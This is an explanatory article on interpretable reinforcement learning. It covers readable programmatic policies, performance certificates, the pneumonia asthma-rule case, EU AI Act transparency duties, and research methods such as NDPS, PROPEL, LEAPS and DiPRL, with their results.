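# Interpretable reinforcement-learning policies: readable programs and performance certificates for high-stakes decisions

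## What a policy is and why people want to read it or have it guaranteed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes a situation, acts, sees what happens next and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and video games and to control robots, and they have proposed it for choosing drug doses and a student's next exercise.

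Most policies today are neural networks, long formulas with thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can follow from input to output. Researchers have developed two remedies. One is to learn the policy in a form people can read, such as a short program or a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an action). The other is to attach a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about what the policy will achieve or avoid.

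### A dosing problem in numbers

In an invented example, an intensive-care patient's blood pressure is either low or stable, and at each check a doctor gives a small or a large dose of a drug that raises it. When the pressure is low, the large dose stabilizes it in 80 percent of patients and the small dose in 60 percent. When the pressure is stable, 95 percent of patients on the small dose go home, compared with 85 percent on the large dose, because the large dose has side effects. In both cases, the rest die. Going home earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

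These facts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the patient came to have low pressure makes no difference.

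A policy assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one patient's stay, and the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over chance outcomes. Under the policy "large dose when low, small dose when stable", the expected return is 0.95 from the stable state and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 from the low state. These two numbers are the policy's value function, V. The Q-function gives the expected return when the doctor first takes a given action and then follows the policy. Q(low, small) is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so departing from the policy once in the low state leads to an expected 19 more deaths per 100 patients. V and Q are survival probabilities here only because the reward is 1 for survival. In general, they are expected totals of whatever the designer chose to reward.

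An agent does not start with the percentages. If it learns by trial, it tries doses and corrects its estimates. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table of Q-values and after each step moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the state that came next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose Q(low, large) is 0.50 and the patient moves to stable pressure, where the highest entry is 0.90. With r = 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the entry for (low, large) rises to 0.54. Repeated updates carry the value of a late outcome back, one step at a time, to the early decision that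 helped to cause it.

Two states and two doses need a table of four entries. A real patient has dozens of measurements, many of them continuous, and no table can hold every combination. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, or trains a network that outputs the action directly. Both approaches produce a neural policy.

Learning by trial also means giving some patients the worse dose to find out that it is worse. This can be done in a simulator but mostly not on a hospital ward, so medical agents often learn from records of what doctors did and what followed. Those records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

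### Readable in itself, or explained afterwards

"Large dose when low, small dose when stable" is a readable policy because the sentence states the whole rule for choosing the dose. A neural policy that gives the same doses is a black box, but many tools exist to explain such policies after training, for instance by marking the measurements that most influenced one decision. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "interpretability" for the first case, where it is a property of the model, and "explainability" for the second, where someone performs an extra operation on a finished model. Saulières makes much the same distinction, and also classifies methods by whether they explain the whole policy, one sequence of events, or one action.

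The distinction matters most when the explanation is wrong. A common technique trains a decision tree to copy a network's actions. If the hospital then replaces the network with the tree, the tree is a readable policy, and a doctor can find any copying mistakes by reading it. If the network still chooses the doses and the tree is only used to explain them, a doctor who reads the tree learns about the network only where the two agree. Of the 35 works on interpretable policies that Saulières lists as using decision trees (27) or programs (eight), 22 imitate an existing opaque policy.

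The form of a policy does not determine whether a person can read it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* calls a model simulatable if a human can simulate its inner workings, which it says depends on the model's size. A very deep decision tree may therefore fail the test, while a neural network with only a few hidden nodes may pass.

An interpretable policy may let people follow a single decision, understand the whole policy, or both. A nurse follows a single decision by working out one patient's dose by hand. Understanding the whole policy means being able to tell what it will do for every patient who might arrive. A decision tree ten questions deep has up to 1,024 endpoints. The nurse can follow one patient down it in ten steps, but hardly anyone will read all 1,024 endpoints and notice that one of them is dangerous. A weighted sum of forty measurements fits on a page and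 shows whether each measurement raises or lowers the dose, but calculating a single dose takes forty multiplications. A clinician who must defend one decision needs to be able to follow it, while a committee that approves a policy for a whole ward needs to understand all of it.

The policy's inputs must also mean something to the reader. Even a three-line decision tree is useless to a doctor if it tests whether "component 7" exceeds 0.3. Readability also depends on the reader, since an engineer, a patient and a legislator find different things clear.

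### Certificates and what they assume

A certificate is a quantity or function that guarantees something about a policy's outcomes under stated assumptions. It may give a lower bound on the expected return or an upper bound on the probability of some disaster. People can verify the guarantee without trusting the training.

If the percentages in the dosing example are correct and everyone accepts them, the calculation 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 proves that the policy saves 76 percent of the patients who arrive with low pressure, and anyone can check it. A certificate of this kind relies on a known model of the environment and is only as good as that model.

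Without a model, one can run the policy and count how often it succeeds. If 760 of 1,000 trial patients survive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies with 95 percent confidence that the true survival rate is at least 0.76 − √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 0.72. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the drug works, but it assumes that the trial patients are independent of one another and resemble later patients. Some algorithms issue a new bound before every episode, while the policy is still changing.

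Past records are a third, weaker basis for a guarantee, because the doctors who made them followed their own judgment, not the new policy. A guarantee computed from such records typically assumes that doctors at least sometimes gave similar patients the dose that the new policy would give. It also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, something nobody can confirm from the records alone.

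Readability does not bring a certificate with it. "Give 5 milligrams whenever the pressure is low" is about as readable as a policy can be, and no amount of rereading will tell anyone how many patients survive under it. Now take a neural network with a million weights and place after it one line of code that cuts any larger dose down to 10 milligrams. The combined system certainly never gives more than 10 milligrams, and an inspector can check this without understanding a single weight. (Whether 10 milligrams is safe for a given patient lies outside the guarantee.)

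### The asthma rule

Most of the motivation for this work comes from medicine and education, where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. Outcomes also come late. An exercise chosen in October may show its effect only in a June exam, so a bad policy can run for months before anyone has reason to doubt it. A doctor or teacher must also justify the decision to a patient, a parent or a court, and can't do that just by saying a neural network made it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* adds the engineering reason that people can inspect a transparent system before they deploy it and check that it relies on meaningful relations in the data rather than accidental ones.

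Hospital data contain plenty of accidental ones. The standard example comes from a project of the mid-1990s on pneumonia, and the main account of it is by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It concerns prediction and involves no reinforcement learning. The project's aim was to estimate each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate estimates. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.)

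One of the other methods tested produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was dangerous as a guide to admission, since hospitals following it would have sent home patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

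The team dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. It could have fixed the asthma error in the networks, for example by retraining them without that feature, but it worried about errors it could not see. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned to treat pregnancy as protection against pneumonia. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one visible weight.

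Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few pairwise terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many trees, so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data. The asthma effect appeared again, and this time chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

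According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably also learned the misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had found no rules about them. So although people can see a readable model's own errors, they can't rely on it to reveal those of a black box trained on the same data. The asthma rule was also easy to catch because any doctor would find it absurd, and a wrong rule that looked plausible might have gone unnoticed.

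Whether the rule is wrong depends on how it is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide what care patients get.

A reinforcement learner is always on the second side of that line, because its output is the decision. In the asthma example, if the records list intensive care as an action, the agent can learn, correctly, that asthmatic patients do well after intensive care. But it has almost no cases of asthmatic patients whom doctors sent home, so its Q-value for sending them home is close to a guess. If the records leave intensive care out, the original error recurs unchanged. Caruana and colleagues note that better data are hard to get, since it is usually unethical to alter or randomise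 patients' care to collect them.

### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the laws that cover such products. The second is if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include uses in education.

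The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of the second route. Systems that grade exams or place students in a course level are high-risk, but a language app that people use voluntarily is not. Adaptive tutoring is harder to classify. Point 3 of Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the outcomes are used to steer a student's learning, which seems to cover a policy that picks the next exercise based on the student's last answers. Yet the Commission says that a learning companion that adjusts material and pace for neurodivergent students is not high-risk, because it is not meant to grade or assess them. These examples accompany draft classification guidelines, on which the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026.

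For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the deployer, such as a hospital or school, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that may change it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it. Neither article requires the policy itself to be readable or requires a mathematical proof. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which allows for explanations produced afterwards.

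These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

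If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision. A student refused a place could use this right, but a patient could not if the system is high-risk only as a medical device. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear how much practical effect the right will have before December 2027.

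## Learning a policy as a program in a small language

Engineers have long written readable policies by hand, such as a thermostat's rule to "heat when the room is below 19 degrees". Learning such rules with an algorithm is harder than training a neural network, and much of the research on programmatic policies is about working around that difficulty.

### Why a program is harder to learn than a network

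A slight change to one weight of a neural network usually changes the expected return only slightly. Training algorithms rely on this. They estimate the gradient, the direction of change that raises the return fastest, then take a small step in that direction and repeat.

Programs mostly provide no useful gradient to follow. Consider the rule "if the pressure is below 65, give the large dose, otherwise the small one". There is no intermediate step between "below" and "above", and swapping them reverses nearly every dose. Adjusting the threshold is also difficult. If the monitor reports whole numbers, lowering the threshold from 65 to 64.5 changes nobody's dose, while lowering it to 64 changes the dose of every patient who reads exactly 64. The return therefore stays constant over a range of thresholds, where its gradient is zero, and then jumps.

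The number of candidates also grows quickly. If a program is a single if-then-else whose condition tests one of 29 sensors and whose two branches each react to one sensor, there are 29 × 29 × 29 = 24,389 possible programs, even before choosing constants. Researchers therefore use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar determines which policies can be expressed. A more restrictive grammar shortens the search and makes the result easier to read, but it may rule out every good policy.

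### A program that drives a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) set out to learn a program that drives a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their policies received readings from 29 sensors and set the steering and acceleration.

A program in this language takes the history of each sensor's readings as input. An expression is a number, a variable, a basic operation such as addition, a "peek" or a "fold". Peek picks one reading from a history, so peek(h, −1) is the latest reading and peek(h, −2) is the one before it. Fold combines the readings in a history. For example, fold(+, h) adds them up. In the racing experiments, fold covers only the five latest readings.

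This language still allows far too many programs, so the team added a sketch, a restricted grammar whose gaps the algorithm fills in. The sketch encodes the engineering knowledge that switching between PID controllers can often control a machine well.

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller keeps a measurement near a target, as cruise control keeps a car near 100 kilometres per hour. It adds up three terms:

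action = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

The proportional term pushes harder the further the reading is from the target. The integral term adds up recent errors, so a small but persistent shortfall, say on a long hill, leads to a stronger push. The derivative term reduces the push when the reading is already rising fast, which prevents overshooting. The sketch permits either one such controller or an if-then-else, possibly nested, that chooses between controllers. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest readings with zero. The algorithm has to find the sensors, the constants and the switching conditions.

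The search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. An ordinary deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, DDPG, trains a neural network to drive. This network is the oracle.
2. The oracle drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the oracle's actions.
3. NDPS lists program templates with blanks for the constants, shorter ones first, and fills in the blanks so that each program's actions come close to the oracle's. The best imitators then race, and the one with the highest reward becomes the current program.
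4. The current program drives a lap. For each situation on that lap, NDPS computes what the oracle would have done and adds the answer to its records.
5. NDPS generates neighbours of the current program by deleting parts of it and regrowing them under the sketch's rules. It refits the constants and keeps the neighbour that is closest to the oracle on all the records so far.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reward stops improving.

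Comparing the program with the oracle gives the search an easier target than reward does, because it scores every decision separately. A lap's reward combines a long series of decisions into one number, which makes it hard to tell which decision was bad. NDPS computes the distance from the oracle as Σ ‖e(h) − o(h)‖, where e(h) is the program's action after history h, o(h) is the oracle's, and the sum runs over the recorded histories. It tunes the program's constants with Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradient. This method builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants and uses it to choose which values to try next.

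Step 4, called input augmentation, uses a method from DAgger, a standard imitation-learning algorithm, to handle situations that the program can't learn by copying the oracle's laps. For example, a half-learned program may steer towards a wall, where the oracle never goes, so records of the oracle's laps don't show what to do there.

NDPS found this acceleration program on Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks:

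```
if   (0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0) and (0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0)
then   3.97 * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else   3.97 * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the middle of the track, which is 0. The two tests on the first line are both true only if TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, so the "then" branch applies when the car is almost exactly in the middle. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The "then" branch is a PID controller that aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and its three lines are the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The "else" branch is the same controller with a target of 0.40. The program therefore holds the engine at a moderate speed, slightly higher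 when the car is centred.

The constants make the program respond strongly to even a small sudden rise in engine speed. Suppose the car is off-centre and the engine has run steadily at 0.38. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.08, and the other two terms are close to zero, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has instead just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the derivative term is 48.79 × (−0.01), or about −0.49, and the total is about −0.41. The program then cuts the acceleration sharply, although the engine is still below its target speed.

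The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller, with no conditions, that keeps TrackPos near zero. Of the 29 sensors, the two programs use only TrackPos and RPM, so neither can react to a bend until the car starts to drift from the middle of the track. A reader can learn this from the code in a few minutes, while establishing the same about a neural network would take a lot of test driving.

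### What the car programs cost and what they needed

The program was slower than the network it imitated. Verma and colleagues also ran their search with parts removed and gave each version twelve hours to find a program that could complete a three-lap race.

| Driver | Average lap, easy track | Average lap, hard track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the oracle) | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
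| NDPS without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the oracle | 2:07.09 | none found |
| Search without input augmentation | none found | none found |
| Search without the sketch | none found | none found |

The program's laps took 13 percent longer than the network's on the easy track and 45 percent longer on the hard one. A single PID controller did about as well as the program on the easy track, but the if-then-else saved about six seconds a lap on the hard one. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a race, so much of the program's driving skill came from the engineers who proposed switching between PID controllers.

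The program steered more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering actions was 0.13 on the easy track and 0.25 on the hard one, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. The team also used an automatic solver to prove bounds on the programs' outputs.

Results were mixed on three simpler control problems. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the best program scored −108, just above the −110 that counts as solving the task. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it scored 183 and missed the threshold of 195. The networks passed both thresholds. All these environments supply clean, named measurements, so the experiments don't show that the method would work from camera images.

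### Keeping the network close to what a program can express

NDPS trains its oracle once and never changes it. The oracle may drive well in a way that no program in the language can copy, and the closest program may then drive badly. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss in performance the distillation gap. Their algorithm, PROPEL, alternates between improving the network and improving the program.

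In each round, PROPEL adds a small neural correction to the current program π, so that the car drives with π + λf, where f is a neural network and λ is a small number. Gradient training improves f while π stays fixed. PROPEL then searches for the program that best imitates the combination, again using input augmentation, and that program starts the next round. Because λ is small, the combined policy stays close to a program the language can express. Mathematically, PROPEL takes a gradient step in a large space of policies where gradients exist and then projects the result back onto the programs.

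The paper includes a guarantee. After T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program in the language by at most an amount of order

σ √(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error in the imitation step. More rounds shrink 1/T but do not remove ε or β. Those errors don't build up from round to round, however. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local dips), which is a strong assumption for a car that can crash.

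The team trained every method 25 times on each of five tracks. On Aalborg, the median best lap was 147 seconds for PROPEL's programs, 163 for NDPS and 101 for the network. On the two hardest tracks, the network crashed in 68 and 92 percent of runs, while PROPEL's programs crashed in 16 percent on each. NDPS had the same crash rates as the network on all five tracks, as expected of a method that copies a fixed driver. A version of PROPEL that produced decision trees instead of programs was faster on every track but crashed more often on the harder ones.

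This reliability came partly from PROPEL's starting point, a simple hand-written PID controller that never crashed but took over five minutes to complete a lap on one of the easier tracks. When the team started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks.

### Searching a map of programs

The racing programs contain no loops. NDPS finds them by imitating a network, and PROPEL by imitating a program with a neural correction added. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does not use imitation, and it allows "while" and "repeat" loops. Its programs run in Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around walls and picks up or puts down markers. Karel was designed to teach beginners to program (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing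 Strategies*). The robot can sense only whether the cells in front of it and to its sides are clear and whether there is a marker in its own cell.

The method, LEAPS, first generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train two networks. An encoder turns each program into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a program. Programs with different text can behave identically, like "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". The training therefore also rewards the networks for reproducing each program's behaviour, which tends to give programs that act alike similar lists of numbers.

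For a new task, LEAPS searches the map by drawing a batch of points, decoding them into programs, running the programs, and using their rewards to decide where to draw the next batch. Unlike an edit to program text, a small move on the map tends to produce a small change in behaviour, so the search is much more like tuning continuous numbers.

LEAPS scored the maximum of 1.00 on climbing stairs and on escaping a maze. On Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, it scored 0.45, while a neural network that received the whole grid scored 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues attribute LEAPS's lower score to its random training programs, most of which are shorter and simpler than a program that solves Harvester. LEAPS can also need to try many programs during its search. In a rerun by Krishnan and colleagues, it tried 295 different programs on the maze and 30,278 on the TopOff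 task. Their method trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write the programs, and it reached similar scores on most tasks after trying between 28 and 63 programs.

The LEAPS paper also includes a small test of whether readability is useful. Non-experts read three imperfect programs and edited them by hand. Three edits raised the reward by 97 percent on average, and five raised it by 125 percent. The acknowledgments list three participants, so this is at most weak evidence that people can repair such programs.

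### Programs with a memory of what they are doing

Getting out of a tight parking space means repeating a manoeuvre, and the number of repetitions depends on the gap. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, represent such behaviour as a state machine. It has a few modes, each with a simple action, and conditions for switching between them. One learned policy for leaving a parking space has three working modes:

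- Mode 1 drives forward and to the left. It switches to mode 2 when the car in front is within about 0.3 units, or to mode 3 once the car has room to leave.
- Mode 2 drives backward and slightly to the right, and returns to mode 1 when the car behind is about equally close.
- Mode 3 drives forward and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane, and then the policy ends.

Modes 1 and 2 form a loop that repeats as often as necessary. A policy that works for a gap needing two rounds should also work for one needing six. Inala and colleagues call this property inductive generalization.

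State machines are difficult to train because they switch abruptly between modes. Making the switches probabilistic gives the algorithm a gradient, but the paper reports that training still gets stuck on mediocre policies. It therefore uses a teacher and a student. For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a good manoeuvre as a fixed, loop-free sequence of actions and durations, which gradient methods can optimise. The student then fits a state machine to all of these manoeuvres. In the next round, the teacher looks for manoeuvres that earn a high reward and that the current student would be likely to produce. This moves the teacher's manoeuvres closer to the student's, much as PROPEL keeps its network near its program.

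The method needs a model of how the car moves. It suits tasks with few modes, because the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. No task in the paper needed more than four. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) extends the idea to longer tasks by using whole programs as the modes, and it finds these programs in a LEAPS-style map.

### Gradient training that ends in a real program

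Another way around the missing gradient is to blend many programs together, train the blend, and extract one program at the end. An earlier method, π-PRL, builds a tree in which every position holds probabilities for the pieces of code that could go there. The policy's action is a weighted mixture over all the programs in the tree. π-PRL also replaces each hard test with a smooth curve. For example, instead of testing whether x exceeds 0, the blend gives the "then" branch a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. A slight change to any constant now changes the policy slightly, so gradient training works.

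Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) show in *DiPRL* that a blend can perform well because several programs contribute to it, so performance can fall when only the most likely program is kept at the end. In one task, where a simulated two-legged runner has to clear hurdles, the blend scored 250 on average. The extracted program scored −849, and further training raised that only to −444.

DiPRL keeps the blend but pushes it towards a single program during training by penalizing high entropy. The entropy H measures how widely the probability is spread over programs, and is zero when one program has all of it. If training ends with entropy H, extraction deletes programs that hold at most 1 − e⁻ᴴ of the probability, which is less than H. At an entropy of 0.01, for example, it deletes less than 1 percent of the blend. The possible loss in return is at most the deleted share times Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the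 largest difference in value between the kept and deleted parts and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the bound is only useful when the entropy is very low.

If the penalty takes effect too early, training settles on a poor program before it has explored better ones, so DiPRL adjusts the penalty automatically. Its final program scored 724 on the hurdle task. On a task in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, its program there scored 220, while the π-PRL blend scored 363 and the program extracted from that blend scored −506. On five simpler tasks with a few discrete actions, DiPRL's programs tied with a neural network on one and scored slightly to moderately lower on the other four. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

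For CartPole, DiPRL found this program, which reaches the maximum score of 500:

```
if (-0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0)
then push left
else push right
```

The angle of the pole has the largest weight. When the pole leans to the right, the angle is positive, the sum tends to be negative, and the program pushes the cart to the right, back under the pole. This is easy to follow with four measurements. But every condition in DiPRL's language is a weighted sum like this one, so a program for a robot with dozens of measurements has conditions with dozens of terms, nested up to six levels deep. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand the programs. Their language also has no loops, and they warn that DiPRL may produce a readable but inferior program on tasks that need loops.

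### Scheduling a workshop

The same team applied programmatic policies to factory scheduling. In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "first in, first out" or "shortest processing time first". Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which learns a program that chooses among five such rules at each step. One learned program reads:

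```
if (1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0)
then most work remaining
else if (-1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0)
then least operations remaining
else shortest processing time
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how balanced the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the shortest remaining operation times are. A foreman already knows the three rules the program can choose. The switching conditions are harder to grasp because each combines five quantities, but the signs show how each quantity affects the choice. For example, the more machines are available, the less likely the program is to choose "most work remaining".

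ProRL searches for a program without an oracle. It changes the program's structure at random, tunes each variant's constants by Bayesian optimization, and keeps the best variant. The only reward is the finishing time of the whole schedule. A neural network trained to choose among the same five rules learned poorly from a reward that came so late.

On the largest benchmark problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took on average 1.0 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1 percent for the neural rule-chooser and 3.9 percent for CP-SAT, a conventional solver that had an hour per problem. On small problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the solver almost matched the best known schedules, while ProRL's took 9.1 percent longer. After training on only 100 practice schedules, which took about 50 seconds, ProRL already beat the neural rule-chooser, which had trained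 on 10,000 for over an hour.

ProRL trained a separate program for each problem and was scored on that same problem. The results show that a short program can schedule a known set of jobs well, but they don't show whether the same program could be reused on new jobs.

### Do programs carry over better to new conditions?

Researchers have claimed from the start that programs, besides being readable, keep working in conditions they were not trained for. They argue that a short program has no room to memorise the details of its training environment. If this were true, it would be a strong reason to accept a slower program, since a policy learned in one hospital or school usually has to work in another.

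The first evidence came from racing, where Verma and colleagues trained programs and neural networks to drive on each of two tracks, then tested them on two unseen tracks of comparable difficulty. The programs completed all four test races, while the networks crashed in every one. On the Ruudskogen track, one network covered 3,232 metres of a lap of about 3,270 before crashing.

They also blocked the TrackPos and RPM sensors at random. When each sensor returned nothing half of the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing and the network drove 21. At 90 percent blocking, the program drove 200 metres and the network 17. They chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them, so the test did not favour the programs.

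The PROPEL results were weaker. Verma and colleagues took drivers trained on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, for a total of 20 combinations. The programs typically finished in ten and the networks in two. Eight of the programs' ten successes were on the two easiest tracks, so they finished in only two of the twelve combinations on the other three. In the two combinations where both finished, the network was faster, once by more than half. Verma and colleagues write that there is much room for improvement.

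Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived new tracks because they drove slowly. A network trained to go as fast as possible on an easy track never learns to brake for a sharp bend. To test this, they kept the network and changed the reward, which at each moment is

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − (speed × distance from the middle)

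The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable relative to staying in the middle.

| Track | Program (2018) | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Hard track (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
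| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

One change to the reward removed most of the gap between the networks and the program. Of the networks that learned the easy track with the cautious reward, 76 percent also completed CG track 2 and 69 percent completed E-Road. All the networks that learned the hard track completed both of its test tracks, and they were over half a minute faster than the program on Ruudskogen.

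It did not make the networks learn reliably. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the easy track and only four of 15 the hard one, so the percentages describe a successful minority. A developer can see which networks fail on the training track and discard them. The harder problem is that about a quarter of the remaining networks completed the training track but crashed on a new one.

Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if someone found faster ones. They did not test this, but the older results are consistent with it. PROPEL's programs for Aalborg were faster than those of NDPS, but they usually crashed on Alpine 2, which the 2018 NDPS program had completed. The two papers ran their trials differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

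### Giving the network the program's inputs

In Karel, the inputs explained the gap between programs and networks. Trivedi and colleagues had moved their programs from small grids to 100 × 100 grids, where the programs still scored 1.00 on the stairs and maze tasks. A network with the same local perceptions fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on the maze. A network that received the whole grid scored zero on both tasks. However, its input changes size with the grid, so the team had to retrain it from scratch on the large one, and its score therefore doesn't measure transfer.

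Rajabpour and colleagues used a small, plain network that takes the robot's local perceptions plus its last action as input. On a staircase, the surrounding cells look the same going up and going down, but the network can use the last action to tell the two apart. It scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks tested, on both small and large grids. On TopOff it did much better than the LEAPS program, whose score fell from 0.81 to 0.21. On Harvester both scored close to zero on the large grid.

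An agent that senses only the nearest cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. An agent that receives the whole grid can instead learn accidental patterns in the positions of distant walls, which don't hold on a new grid. LEAPS programs could not learn such patterns because their language cannot refer to distant walls. Restricting the inputs helped LEAPS generalize, and a neural network's inputs can be restricted in the same way.

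### Where programs keep an advantage

The parking task was harder for both kinds of policy. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 units and tested them on tighter gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. Averaged over all policies and trials, the networks' success rate fell from 86 percent in training to 18 percent in the test, and the state machines' rate fell from 26 to 16 percent. The networks were still slightly better on average in the test, but two state machines solved all 100 test cases. No network did, although 40 percent of them had solved all 100 training cases.

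Which measure matters depends on how many policies someone can train. A network would do slightly better than a state machine if they had to use the only policy they trained, though both would do badly. If they could train many and keep the best, they would choose a state machine, because two of the state machines had found the back-and-forth loop that works for any gap. The language could express the right policy, but the learning algorithm seldom found it.

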